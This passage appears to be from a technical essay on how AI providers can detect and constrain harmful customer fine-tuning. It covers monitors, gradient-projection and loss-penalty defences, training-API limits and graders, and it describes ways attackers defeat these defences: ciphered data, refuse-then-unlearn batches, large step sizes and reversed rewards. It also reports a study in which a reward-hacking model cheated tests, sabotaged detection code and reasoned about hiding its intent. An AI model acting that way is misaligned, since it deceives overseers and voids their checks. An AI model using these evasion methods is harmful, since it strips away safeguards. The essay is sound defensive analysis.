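Youstra and colleagues studied customers who use encoded training data to get harmful material past a filter. Their monitor, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, detected 97 to 100 per cent of encoded harmful prompts, depending on the code. OpenAI's standard moderation filter detected almost none. The researchers did not test the monitor against attackers who knew about it and tried to avoid it.

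Subliminal traits may also leave detectable traces. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), ordinary data audits would miss the hidden signal, but the gradients that the data produces correlate with the teacher's trait in some cases. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student from its trained weights alone. A provider has both gradients and weights on its own machines. However, these experiments mostly concerned simple traits such as a favourite animal, while a provider would be looking for something vaguer, such as a willingness to deceive.

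Looking at a customer's jobs together gives the provider more chances to notice an attack. If each malicious job has a 56.2 per cent chance of being detected, independently of the others, an attacker who runs three has only about an 8 per cent chance of escaping detection. In practice, detections aren't independent, because some attacks are much harder to detect than others. An attacker can also spread the jobs among several false accounts. An honest customer that runs 50 jobs has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so a flag is a better reason to have a person review the account than to close it.

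The provider also needs to compare a customer's model with the base model it descends from. Egler and colleagues assumed the model was harmless before fine-tuning, which is reasonable for the provider's own base model but not for a customer's checkpoint. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its notes model ten times, and each job raises the share of harmful requests it answers by one percentage point. An audit that compares each version with the one before it may find every change too small to flag. The server's records show which base model the checkpoint descends from, so the provider can compare the tenth version with that model and find the whole ten-point rise.

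## Can the provider constrain the update itself?

In a managed job, the provider runs the training, so it can change the process to make the same data do less damage, and the customer cannot skip the change. The provider can add to the data, change the loss, edit the gradient or correct the finished weights. All of these require control over the training. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that a developer gives up this control when it releases a model's weights.

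In the best published tests, defences that constrain the update cut the share of harmful replies from over half to about 4%, with almost no loss of performance on the customer's task. They look weaker when other researchers repeat the tests, and few researchers have tested them against customers who know how they work.

### Adding safety examples

The simplest defence is for the provider to mix its own examples, such as dangerous requests paired with refusals, into the customer's dataset. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *SafeGrad*. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 examples. Most taught it to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the rest were harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave the model 1,000 other harmful prompts and used a classifier to count the unsafe replies.

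Adding 100 safety examples cut the share of unsafe replies from 34.9 to 3.1 per cent when 5 per cent of the customer's data was harmful, but only from 53.8 to 37.5 per cent when 25 per cent was harmful. Lisa, a more elaborate method that alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, did worse, at 44.5 per cent.

The choice of examples also matters. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) looked for ordinary, helpful answers that a misaligned model would be unlikely to write. To find them, they trained several models to be misaligned, then picked the answers to which those models assigned a much lower probability than the original model did. They left out refusals because including them made the trained model's other answers less coherent.

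They tested the selection on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, which they fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical advice. Without a defence, the model gave misaligned answers to 19.8 per cent of general questions. Adding selected examples equal to 5 per cent of the dataset reduced this to 1.5 per cent. But the model still gave bad answers to medical questions 52 per cent of the time, the same as without the defence.

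Kaczér and colleagues count that as a success, because they wanted a defence that stops bad behaviour from spreading but still lets the customer teach the task. If a hospital trained a model on wrong doses, the model would behave well on other subjects but still recommend wrong doses.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

The provider can also penalise the model for drifting away from its original behaviour:

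```
loss = customer's loss + λ × drift
```

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drift is usually the KL divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread probability over the next word. If the customer is training an adapter, the provider can compute the divergence without a second copy of the model by switching the adapter off to get the original model's predictions.

On the medical data, this penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8 to 1.6 per cent, and bad medical answers from 52 to 36 per cent. But the penalty applies to every change, including changes the customer wants. Kaczér and colleagues showed this with algebra problems in which they swapped the meanings of the symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The model solved 30 per cent of the easiest swapped problems after ordinary fine-tuning, but none with the penalty. The penalty did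 no harm when they taught the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language it had probably seen little of, and accuracy rose from 41.6 to 44.6 per cent. A hospital's discharge notes are probably closer to the Faroese case, since they don't require the model to unlearn anything.

Another penalty targets a narrower sign of trouble. A language model reads text through hundreds of attention heads, components that each decide how much one word should draw on the others. Many heads put most of their attention on a single token, often the first, that carries little meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, measured how much attention each head gives the sink when the model processes a harmful answer, and subtracted the amount it gives when the model processes a refusal. As they put more harmful examples into the training data, more heads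 had a positive difference. Their method, also called Surgery, penalises those heads:

```
loss = customer's loss + λ × average over heads of max(0, difference)
```

They tested it on models fine-tuned to solve school maths problems, with 10 per cent harmful data:

| Model | Harmful replies, without and with Surgery | Maths accuracy, without and with Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.6%, 8.9% | 64.7%, 68.5% |
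| Gemma-2-9B | 27.3%, 8.2% | 77.0%, 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3%, 11.3% | 90.7%, 89.7% |

Surgery adds only about three minutes to an eleven-minute job. It needs a set of harmful answers and a set of refusals, which a provider can get from public datasets. It also needs careful tuning, because raising λ from 300 to 500 on the Qwen model doubled the share of harmful replies to 22.2 per cent.

### Removing the conflict from the gradient

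Adding a safety loss to the customer's loss also adds their gradients. If the customer's gradient opposes the safety gradient strongly enough, the combined update still makes the model less safe. Gradient surgery, which is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' method despite the name, removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient before adding the two.

In SafeGrad, Yi and colleagues' version, the provider computes two gradients at each step: *c* from a batch of the customer's examples and *s* from a batch of safety examples. It then takes their dot product, *c · s*, by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A negative dot product means that a small step to lower the customer's loss would raise the safety loss. In that case, the provider replaces *c* with

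```
c' = c - (c · s / |s|²) × s
```

where |*s*|² is the dot product of *s* with itself. If there is no conflict, *c'* is simply *c*. The gradient for the step is then *c'* + ρ*s*, where ρ sets how strongly to push towards safety. Yi and colleagues normally set it to 1.

Suppose a model has only two trainable weights, and the gradients are *c* = (5, 1) and *s* = (−1, 1). Their dot product is 5 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −4, so they conflict. Since |*s*|² is 2, the formula gives

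```
c' = (5, 1) - (-4 / 2) × (-1, 1)
   = (5, 1) + (-2, 2)
   = (3, 3)
```

The dot product of (3, 3) and (−1, 1) is zero, so the new gradient no longer works against safety. Adding *s* gives (2, 4). With a step size of 0.01, the possible updates would change the two losses by approximately these amounts:

| Gradient used | Customer's loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's only, (5, 1) | −0.26 | +0.04 |
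| Plain sum of the two, (4, 2) | −0.22 | +0.02 |
| Customer's after projection, (3, 3) | −0.18 | 0 |
| Projection plus safety gradient, (2, 4) | −0.14 | −0.02 |

The plain sum still makes the model less safe, while the full method makes it safer. The customer's loss falls in every case, but only about half as fast with the full method as with no defence.

On the film-review task, SafeGrad kept the share of unsafe replies between 3.3 and 4.4 per cent at every proportion of harmful data that Yi and colleagues tested, up to 25 per cent. Average task accuracy was 93.7 per cent, compared with 94.3 per cent without a defence. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, a job that normally took 0.19 hours took 1.47 hours with SafeGrad.

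The projection may explain only part of SafeGrad's effect. Two gradients conflict when their cosine similarity is negative, and in the example above it is −0.55. Yi and colleagues measured only −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.05, the projection removes a piece only 5 per cent as long as the customer's gradient. The choice of safety loss made a large difference. With 20 per cent harmful data, 11.7 per cent of replies were unsafe under SafeGrad when the safety loss trained the model to imitate written refusals. That fell to 4.4 per cent when the loss instead measured drift from the original model's predictions on the safety prompts.

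### What the projection guarantees

The formula guarantees that a small enough step along the corrected gradient will not raise the safety loss on that batch of safety examples. A provider wants to know that the finished model will refuse dangerous requests, and this guarantee falls short of that in several ways.

The batch contains only a few prompts, so a step that is harmless for them may still weaken refusals on others. Real steps also have a finite size, which can introduce small errors that build up over hundreds of steps.

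The optimiser can also undo the projection. Yi and colleagues used AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients. If AdamW divided the second number in the example by four, the final gradient of (2, 4) would become (2, 1). The dot product of (2, 1) with the safety gradient is −1, so the step would make the model less safe.

When the safety loss measures drift from the original model, the method also leaves the customer's first update unchanged. Before that update, the model being trained is identical to the original, so drift is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The method can only react to drift that has already begun.

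*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof about when the alternating training used by Lisa, another defence, converges. But training can converge on an unsafe model. None of the defences described here comes with a proof that the finished model will keep refusing harmful requests, so none offers a guarantee comparable to a token check. A server can guarantee only that every update passes through the projection.

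### Correcting the finished weights

A provider can also wait until training ends and then repair the adapter. Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this without any safety examples. It compares versions of the original model from before and after its instruction and safety training. The difference gives the directions in which that training moved each layer's weights. Safe LoRA then checks how closely the adapter's change to each layer lines up with those directions. Where they differ too much, it projects the change onto those directions and discards the rest.

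Li and colleagues report that, in Hsu and colleagues' experiments, Safe LoRA kept models about as safe as the original, even after training on purely harmful data. The number of layers that needed correcting varied greatly between models. Because Safe LoRA corrects a whole layer at once, it can also discard changes that the customer's task needs. The provider must have the weights from before safety training, which the model's developer will have but a cloud platform hosting another developer's model may not.

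SaLoRA applies a similar idea earlier, before training starts. The provider uses a small set of harmful prompts and safe responses to identify which internal features the model relies on to refuse, then builds a fixed component into the adapter that keeps the customer's updates at right angles to those features.

Another repair method, Antidote, finds the weights that matter most when the model produces harmful text and sets them to zero. Defences that act during training tend to weaken when the customer chooses a larger step size or more passes through the data, but Antidote's results stayed stable.

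### When other researchers repeat the tests

Each paper tends to report that its own method works best. Yi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the film-review task, and these are the percentages of harmful replies they found:

| Defence | Yi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 34.2% |
| Lisa | 50.2% | 18.7% |
| SafeGrad | 2.9% | 16.1% |
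| Surgery | – | 9.4% |

SafeGrad looks almost perfect in one column and only slightly better than Lisa in the other. Differences in set-up could explain this. Yi and colleagues trained adapters and averaged the results over several proportions of harmful data, while Liu and colleagues trained all the weights with 10 per cent harmful data and used a different classifier to judge the replies. A provider's service will differ from both set-ups, so the provider can't assume that either figure will apply.

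Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) reviewed 24 defences in *SafeTuneBed* and found that over 60 per cent had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method shared. They built a toolkit for running different defences under the same conditions and tried it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with seven tasks.

As the share of harmful data rose from zero to 30 per cent, the model's rate of answering harmful prompts rose from 13 to over 62 per cent with ordinary adapters. With Lisa, it rose from 17 to 49 per cent. Vaccine, which hardens a model before any customer trains it, helped at first, but the rate ended up close to that with no defence, at 41 to 58 per cent. The model's general knowledge hardly changed in any of these tests.

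Li and colleagues found that Lisa helped less on newer models. When roughly one example in ten was harmful, it reduced harmful replies from 89 to 78.5 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B and from 90 to 77.5 per cent on Qwen3-4B.

### Customers who plan around the defence

Most of these experiments simulate an attacker by mixing openly harmful examples from a public collection into the data for a harmless task. In both the SafeGrad and Surgery papers, the provider's safety data came from the same collection as the attacker's examples, which probably makes the attack easier to defend against. Liu and colleagues also tested their trained models on two other sets of harmful prompts, and Surgery still cut harmful replies by more than half. So the protection extends to new prompts, but the models were still trained on the kind of data the defence was designed for.

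A customer who knows the defence can choose different data. Li and colleagues reproduced an attack that uses only ten harmless questions, such as how to build a birdhouse. The attacker first trains the model to refuse all ten until it has memorised the refusals, then trains it to answer them normally. Unlearning those refusals also makes the model refuse far fewer harmful requests. Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell from 74 to 6 per cent, and Qwen3-4B's from 100 to 22 per cent. The attack's inventors found that it also worked against a defence that limits changes to the first few words of a reply.

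Gradient surgery would probably remove little in the first stage of this attack, because training a model to refuse is consistent with the safety examples. It might detect a conflict in the second stage, but by then the model is already fragile.

Halawi and colleagues found another way past added safety data. They taught GPT-4 a cipher through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, then trained it on harmful requests and answers written in that cipher. They also included ordinary refusals in plain English, so the model still behaved well when tested in English. Safety examples in English don't help much against this attack, because the attacker is happy for the model to learn them.

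Customers can also attack by changing the training settings. When Liu and colleagues made the step size ten times larger, the share of harmful replies with Surgery rose from 8.9 to 23.3 per cent. The model also became nearly useless at maths, but an attacker might not care. A cap on the step size would prevent this attack.

### Why accidents are easier to prevent than attacks

For an honest hospital, any loss of refusals is a side effect. Many adapters would produce good discharge notes, and some would leave the model's refusals intact. A defence only has to steer training towards one of those, and the hospital's data does little to counteract this. Yi and colleagues found no conflict between the two gradients when the customer's data was harmless.

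An attacker's data trains the model directly towards the harmful behaviour. No adapter can both fit examples of answering dangerous requests and refuse similar requests, so the defence conflicts with the data at every training step. The attacker can also keep changing the data and trying again against a defence that stays the same from job to job.

After Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on harmless instructions, the model refused 99 per cent of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95 per cent with an ordinary adapter. When they made 5 per cent of the data harmful, it answered 84 per cent of harmful requests even with SaLoRA, compared with 96 per cent without it. Surgery offers more protection against accidents. In Liu and colleagues' maths experiment, which used no harmful data, it reduced harmful replies from 15.1 to 5.5 per cent, and accuracy rose slightly.

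A defence can also make things worse for honest customers. In Hossain and colleagues' SafeTuneBed tests, models with Lisa answered up to 39 per cent of harmful prompts after training on harmless data, while models with ordinary adapters or Vaccine answered 12 to 25 per cent. Lisa did better than these only when the data was heavily contaminated. Before a provider turns on a defence for everyone, it should compare the defence with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data.

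## What still holds when the customer writes the training loop or supplies the reward?

A customer who writes the training loop decides what happens at each step, but every step still runs on the provider's machines. Limits on the base model, the amount of training and the use of the weights therefore hold about as well as in a managed job. Limits that rely on knowing the training plan in advance become much weaker, because the provider no longer receives one. A customer who controls the reward can also teach the model something that doesn't appear in the prompts.

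### One training step on Tinker

Tinker, the service Thinking Machines built for customers at level 3, has four basic functions. According to Thinking Machines, `sample` generates text, `forward_backward` computes gradients, `optim_step` updates the weights, and `save_state` saves the training state.

Suppose the hospital's contractor writes a loop to continue training from notes-v3. One step goes like this:

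1. The contractor's code picks ten examples and converts them to text tokens. It gives each text token a weight, 0 for the patient's record and 1 for the doctor's note, so that the model learns to write notes and not records.
2. The code sends the batch to `forward_backward`. The server runs the model, computes the gradient and keeps it ready for the update. It returns the loss and the log-probability of each text token, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it.
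3. The code calls `optim_step` with a step size and a few other settings, and the server changes the adapter.
4. The code looks at the loss, perhaps samples a few test notes, and picks the next ten examples.

The server receives the text of every example the contractor uses, the weight on every text token, the name of the loss, the optimiser settings and the order of the steps. It also generates all of the model's drafts, so the provider can keep copies. It doesn't receive the contractor's unused data or the code that chose the batch, and the provider can't tell what the next batch will contain.

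The provider can therefore still see everything that changes the weights, but only one batch at a time.

### How a customer's own loss reaches the server

Besides its built-in losses, Tinker accepts a loss function that the customer writes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* explains that this function runs on the customer's machine and isn't sent to the server. The server runs the model and returns the log-probabilities. The customer's machine uses them to compute the loss and its gradient with respect to each log-probability, then sends those gradients back so the server can compute the gradient for the weights.

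The numbers travel as the weights in an ordinary cross-entropy request. If *gi* is the rate at which the customer's loss changes with the log-probability of text token *i*, the server needs the gradient of

```
surrogate loss = sum of gi × log pi
```

with each *gi* held fixed. By the chain rule, this has the same gradient as the customer's loss at the current weights. Cross-entropy is

```
cross-entropy  = - sum of wi × log pi
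```

so the two match when *wi* = −*gi*. The independent Elixir client does the same, and North-Shore-AI's *Tinkex.Training.CustomLoss* documents the weights as the negative of the gradient.

For example, the contractor can train the model to prefer good notes over bad ones, even though the server only computes cross-entropy. If a pair's good note has log-probability *a* and its bad note has log-probability *b*, a suitable loss is −log σ(*a* − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). When the model finds both notes equally likely, the library sends the good note with a weight of 0.5 on every text token and the bad note with −0.5. When *a* exceeds *b* by 2, the weights shrink to about 0.12 and −0.12.

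A caveat that allows only cross-entropy therefore permits almost any loss a customer can compute from log-probabilities, unless the server also restricts the weights. Banning Tinker's custom-loss function wouldn't help, because the contractor could do the same arithmetic in their own code. The provider could require every weight to be 0 or 1, the values that Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* gives for supervised training. The contractor could still choose and repeat examples, but could no longer directly train the model to make a piece of text less likely.

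The provider can tell from the signs of the weights which text the customer is making more likely and which less. But the customer's loss function may also use other inputs, such as a doctor's rating of each note. Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient* specifies that only the target text and the weights go to the server when the loss runs on the customer's side. Fireworks AI's training service also runs the model remotely while the customer's machine computes the loss.

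Tinker has an experimental alternative that sends the loss function to the server. The library converts the function into a list of mathematical operations and uploads that list. According to the Thinking Machines reference, the function can't use other software libraries, branch on the data, or bring in outside tables of numbers. It receives log-probabilities and the inputs the customer names, so it has no direct access to the model's weights. The provider can read the function, which it can't do when the loss runs on the customer's machine, but it also has to run something a customer wrote.

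### Limits that still hold

The customer chooses the base model and the adapter's rank once, when creating a training run, and the server keeps both choices with the run. Later calls to `forward_backward` can't switch the run to another model. According to Thinking Machines Lab, Tinker offers only adapter training, so no sequence of permitted calls changes the base model's own weights. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a training server with the same basic functions that can create either adapter or full-weight runs. On such a server, the provider would need a separate rule to prevent changes to the base model's weights.

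Keeping the customer's code away from the weights is probably the most valuable of these limits for a provider with a closed model. A customer who could run a training script on the machine that holds the model could try to copy out the base weights, perhaps by hiding them in a log file. On Tinker, the loop runs elsewhere and gets back only what the functions return. The experimental losses that run on the server weaken this separation slightly, which is a good reason to keep the permitted operations few and simple.

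Budgets work at least as well as in a managed job, because the server can check the balance before every step and refuse further requests from the customer's loop once the budget is spent. Tinker already enforces storage limits this way. Thinking Machines Lab's *What’s new* explains that when a customer on the free plan reaches 100 GB or 100 checkpoints, Tinker saves one last checkpoint and stops the session.

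The provider needs to decide which tokens count toward the budget. When the loss runs on the customer's machine, each example goes through the model twice, once to get the log-probabilities and once to get the gradient. The contractor's four passes through the data come to 16 million text tokens. If the server counts the text in both requests, the total becomes 32 million, and the contractor's budget of 20 million runs out halfway through the third pass.

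The provider can also keep a complete log, since its server handles every example and every draft. Only the person who created a Tinker session can run its training steps, so Thinking Machines Lab can tie each step to one user as well as to the hospital. The logged text may still go unread, because Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* gives the company the right, but not the obligation, to monitor customers' use and content by automated or manual review. A provider that wants to rely on its log has to pay for that review and tell customers with confidential records that it may happen.

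Customers still have to request an export separately, because `save_state` leaves the checkpoint on the server. To get the files, they have to ask for a download address, as the example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook* does. A newer function saves the weights in a format that other software can load, and can encrypt the files so that only the customer can open them. A provider that wants to test a model before export must therefore do so before encrypting the files.

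If the provider revokes access, the change takes effect at the contractor's next request, and no long job keeps running on the server. The contractor keeps the training loop, the data and any drafts already downloaded, but can no longer use the adapter.

### Limits that weaken

In a managed job, the provider can read all 1,000 of the contractor's examples before training starts, but when the customer writes the loop, the provider sees the last example only when the last batch arrives. Qi and colleagues' attack needed only ten examples and, on Llama-2, five steps, so a provider that reviews its log hourly would find such an attack long after the model had stopped refusing.

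The server could screen each batch before it computes the gradient. If screening took two seconds per batch, the contractor's 400 steps would take about 13 minutes longer, which is tolerable. But screening one batch at a time has the same weakness that Davies, Winsor and colleagues found in judging samples separately. The attack that Li and colleagues reproduced, which first trains a model to refuse ten harmless questions and then trains it to answer them, contains no harmful batch. The damage comes from the order of the batches, which a customer who writes the training loop controls.

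The provider can leave its full review until a customer asks to deploy or export a checkpoint, then examine every batch that went into the checkpoint and test the result. If the weights are harmful, the provider can delete them from its server, which is much easier than dealing with them once they are on a customer's computer. But this review comes too late to prevent misuse of `sample`. Reinforcement learning needs outputs from the half-trained model, so the provider can't keep the model out of use until the review is over. A customer who wants a few hundred harmful answers could collect them during training and never ask to deploy anything.

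For supervised training, the provider could bring back advance review by asking the customer to upload the whole dataset first. After approving the file, the provider would store a hash of each example, and the server would refuse any batch containing an example whose hash wasn't stored. The customer could still choose the order and the loss. This would suit a hospital with a fixed archive of notes, but not a customer whose code writes new examples in response to the model's mistakes, which is one of the main reasons to write a custom loop.

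Rules about the algorithm also become much less effective. Tinker's version of PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, uses clipping to remove the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved about 20 per cent from the sampling model's value. A provider can't rely on this as a limit, because a customer can choose the importance-sampling loss, which has no clipping, or get a similar effect with weighted cross-entropy.

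A server can't check the declared purpose exactly. In a managed job, the provider can at least compare a declared purpose such as "discharge notes" with the complete dataset. With a custom training loop, the contractor may train on discharge notes for 300 steps and on something else for the remaining 100. The server can run a classifier that estimates whether each batch looks medical and flag a sudden change, but a hospital that adds insurance letters in the spring would trigger the same flag.

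### What the provider could do at `optim_step`

All the gradients come together at `optim_step`, whatever loss the customer used, so it is the natural place to constrain the update. The customer's request includes the settings listed in Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker.types.AdamParams*, such as the learning rate (the step size), two averaging factors and a maximum gradient size, where zero means no maximum. A provider could replace any of these with its own limits. Providers already measure gradient size routinely. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, reports it to the customer after each step, and Together AI's training server clips large gradients as part of the step.

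Capping the gradient's size does less than one might expect, because of how Adam, Tinker's default type of optimiser, works. Leaving aside some small corrections, it changes each weight by

```
change = learning rate × m / (√v + eps)
```

where *m* is a running average of recent gradients, *v* is a running average of their squares, and *eps* is normally tiny. If the provider halves every gradient, *m* halves and so does √*v*, and the change stays almost the same. The cap reduces sudden spikes but doesn't slow steady training.

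A cap on the learning rate works better, but not alone. For a weight whose gradient has been zero for a long time and then jumps, the change can reach

```
learning rate × (1 - β1) / √(1 - β2)
```

where β1 and β2 are the averaging factors. With the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, that is about 3.2 times the learning rate. A customer who sets β1 to zero raises it to about 32 times. The right cap also depends on the optimiser. Dimuon, which Tinker introduced as an alternative, needs a learning rate 10 to 100 times larger than AdamW's, so a single cap for both would either cripple Dimuon or leave AdamW almost free.

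A simpler option is for the server to compute the optimiser's proposed change to the weights and shrink it if it is too large. The server could also limit how far the whole adapter moves from its starting point. Both limits are exact, and the customer's loop can't avoid them. But they are only loosely related to the model's behaviour, because a legitimate job may need to move the weights further than an attack does.

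Gradient projection, which removes the part of an update that works against a batch of safety examples, could also run here. So could a penalty for drifting from the original model, if the server added the penalty's gradient to the customer's. Both have extra problems when the customer controls the loop. The customer can sample from the model after every step, see how much of the intended change was blocked, and choose the next batch to compensate. The customer also decides how many steps to run. If the provider uses ten safety examples for each update and the customer sends one example at a time, the provider does roughly ten times as much computation on safety as on the customer's job.

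Honest customers who write their own algorithms need the optimiser to behave as documented, or they can't tell whether a strange result comes from their idea or from the server. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, documents its Adam optimiser as identical to the standard AdamW in PyTorch, the software most researchers use. A provider that edits updates should therefore say so and report how much it changed each one. But the report would also show an attacker how well the attack is working, and I don't see a way to give it to honest customers without also giving it to attackers.

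### Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines enforced an export limit on customers who ran their own training loops when it launched Inkling 2 Small, a model with 594 billion weights, on 5 November 2026. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could fine-tune and sample from the model on Tinker immediately, but they could not download their checkpoints until the company released the model's weights. It planned to do so the following week, after outside testers had finished looking for safety problems. Tinker's changelog confirms the release.

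During those days, a customer could choose the data, the loss and the reward, and change them between steps. None of this let the customer force a download, because downloads had to be requested from the server, which could refuse. The rule also didn't depend on what the model had learned, so the company could apply it without inspecting anyone's adapter.

The company didn't say why it held back the adapters as well, even though an adapter is of little use without its base model. One effect was that every tuned version of the model stayed on the company's servers, where it could have shut them all down if the testers had found something serious. If customers had already downloaded their adapters, those files would have become usable as soon as the base weights leaked or were released.

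The limit had a narrow purpose. It didn't stop anyone from training away the model's refusals that week and sampling the result, and it ended when the weights became public. For a model whose weights the provider never releases, the same rule could last as long as the model does.

The rule applied until testing ended, not until a set date. If a provider had written "export after 12 November" into its capability tokens and the tests had run past that date, the tokens would have permitted export before testing ended. The provider would do better to keep the model's release status in the server's own records and check it on each download.

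### Harmless prompts, harmful reward

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the prompts tell the provider even less about what the model will learn. Suppose the hospital's prompts all ask the model to explain a medicine to a patient. For one prompt, the model writes four drafts, and two of them warn about overdoses. A sensible grader gives those two a score of 1 and the others 0. A common method subtracts the average score, 0.5, to get each draft's advantage, the number that sets how strongly training pushes for or against it:

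| Draft | Sensible grader | Reversed grader |
|---|---|---|
| Warns about overdoses | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Warns about overdoses | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| No warning | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| No warning | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The reversed grader gives a point for leaving the warning out. Both jobs use the same prompts and drafts, but their first updates go in exactly opposite directions. A provider that reviewed only the prompts would approve both.

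The reward can only strengthen something the model already does sometimes. OpenAI warns customers that reinforcement fine-tuning can't improve a model that succeeds at a task 0 per cent of the time. This gives some protection against customers who want to teach a model a dangerous skill it lacks, but less against those who want to remove its refusals. If a model answers a harmful request once in 1,000 tries, a job that samples eight responses to each of 1,000 such prompts would produce about eight harmful answers, and the grader could reward every one.

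### Who runs the grader

In OpenAI's own service, which the company is now winding down, OpenAI runs the grader and can see its settings, because the customer submits them with the job. In OpenAI's example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half the score comes from comparing one field with a reference answer, and the other half from a second model that follows written marking instructions. Scoring takes place after an automated screening of both the training and test sets.

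A provider in that position can read the grading instructions before training. It also needs to read the reference answers, because a grader that awards a point for matching the reference will reward harmful answers if the references are harmful, and its instructions will look harmless either way.

The provider can also test the grader by writing a safe reply and an unsafe reply to the same prompt and seeing which scores higher. It would learn more from this than from reading the code, particularly if the grader is a model whose judgements are hard to predict. The test could still miss a grader that favours unsafe replies only on rare prompts. While the job runs, the provider could look at the model's highest-scoring replies to see what the training is rewarding.

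If the customer hosts the grader, the provider can still send it test replies, but the customer can change it at any time, so it might score sensibly during the test and reward something else later.

On Tinker, the grader can run entirely on the customer's side. For reinforcement learning, the server receives the drafts, the log-probabilities recorded when the model wrote them, and an advantage for each text token. It doesn't receive the reward code, so the provider can't tell from this data whether an advantage came from a careful medical review or a one-line word count. The customer can also send advantages that don't come from any grader.

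Some customers run an environment, a simulated setting in which the model takes several actions before it gets a score. The hospital might build a copy of its records system and let the model look up medicines, check for interactions and write the note. The server receives the text of each exchange, because the model has to read the environment's replies before it can act again. But it can't verify whether the mock system saved the note, or whether a message reading "all checks passed" was true.

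The provider still has the drafts and their advantages, so it could try to infer the reward by using a strong model to identify what the favoured drafts have in common. This would probably catch the reversed overdose grader quite quickly. A customer who expected the check could mix in thousands of ordinary examples or reward a pattern that looks innocent, so the result is an estimate, as with any other behaviour test.

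A stricter rule would require that the server's own model wrote every draft in a reinforcement request. Otherwise, a customer could write harmful answers elsewhere, submit them as drafts and give them high advantages. Tinker has a feature that could support this rule. When customers use a training method called StableReinforce, the server records information about each sampled draft, and later training requests refer to the draft by an ID number. Thinking Machines built this to keep training stable, but a provider could use the same approach to confirm where each draft came from. The customer would still choose the prompts and the advantages.

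### When a model learns to cheat

A customer's grader can cause problems even when it isn't malicious. Graders often have loopholes, and a model that finds one gets a high score without doing the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else such a model learns.

Researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it several ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training it on documents that described them or by mentioning them in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming environments from Anthropic's training, chosen because they were vulnerable to these tricks. One trick is to call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program with a code meaning success before the tests can fail.

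The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its scores also worsened on tests of other bad behaviour that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Half its responses to questions about its goals included reasoning about how to hide bad intentions behind a safe-looking answer.

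The set-up made the problem more likely than it would be for most customers, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose vulnerable tasks. They also started from a pretrained model, while a hospital would usually train an adapter on a model that had already had safety training. But the environments were real, and the grader was not designed to reward sabotage. A hospital whose grader gives full marks whenever the records system reports "note saved" could reward cheating without meaning to.

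A provider can look for cheating in the drafts because its own server generates them. A call to `sys.exit(0)` is easy to find, but it can be legitimate, and the code needed to tell whether it is cheating may be on the customer's machine. The best remedy is for the customer to fix the grader, so a provider might help most by showing customers the suspicious drafts.

Another remedy in the Anthropic study was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This resembles the earlier experiment in which training on insecure code caused no wider misbehaviour when users had openly asked for such code. A provider that runs the training loop could add this instruction itself, but when the customer runs the loop, the customer writes the prompts, so the provider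 can only recommend it.

Ordinary safety training afterwards was less reliable. Training on conversational prompts made the model behave well in conversational tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A provider that tests the hospital's new checkpoint only by chatting with it could therefore approve a model that still cheats when it has access to the records system.

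## Can the provider enforce the limit when the model is used?

As long as a tuned model stays on the provider's servers, the provider can test it before the hospital uses it, check each prompt and reply, and switch the model off. The provider can enforce its decision to run the model or not without exception, but the tests and filters behind that decision sometimes block permitted uses and allow prohibited ones.

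Suppose the contractor has trained notes-v4 and the hospital wants to deploy it:

1. The server runs test prompts through notes-v4 and scores the replies.
2. If the model passes, the server records a permission to serve it. Otherwise it refuses to deploy the model.
3. In daily use, a filter checks each prompt and each reply.
4. The server logs the request, the filter's scores and, if the contract allows, the text.
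5. If the log or a later test reveals a problem, the provider withdraws the permission and the server stops running notes-v4.

### Tests before deployment

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests every finished model in 13 categories, including threats, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If the share of passing replies in any category falls below that category's threshold, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed.

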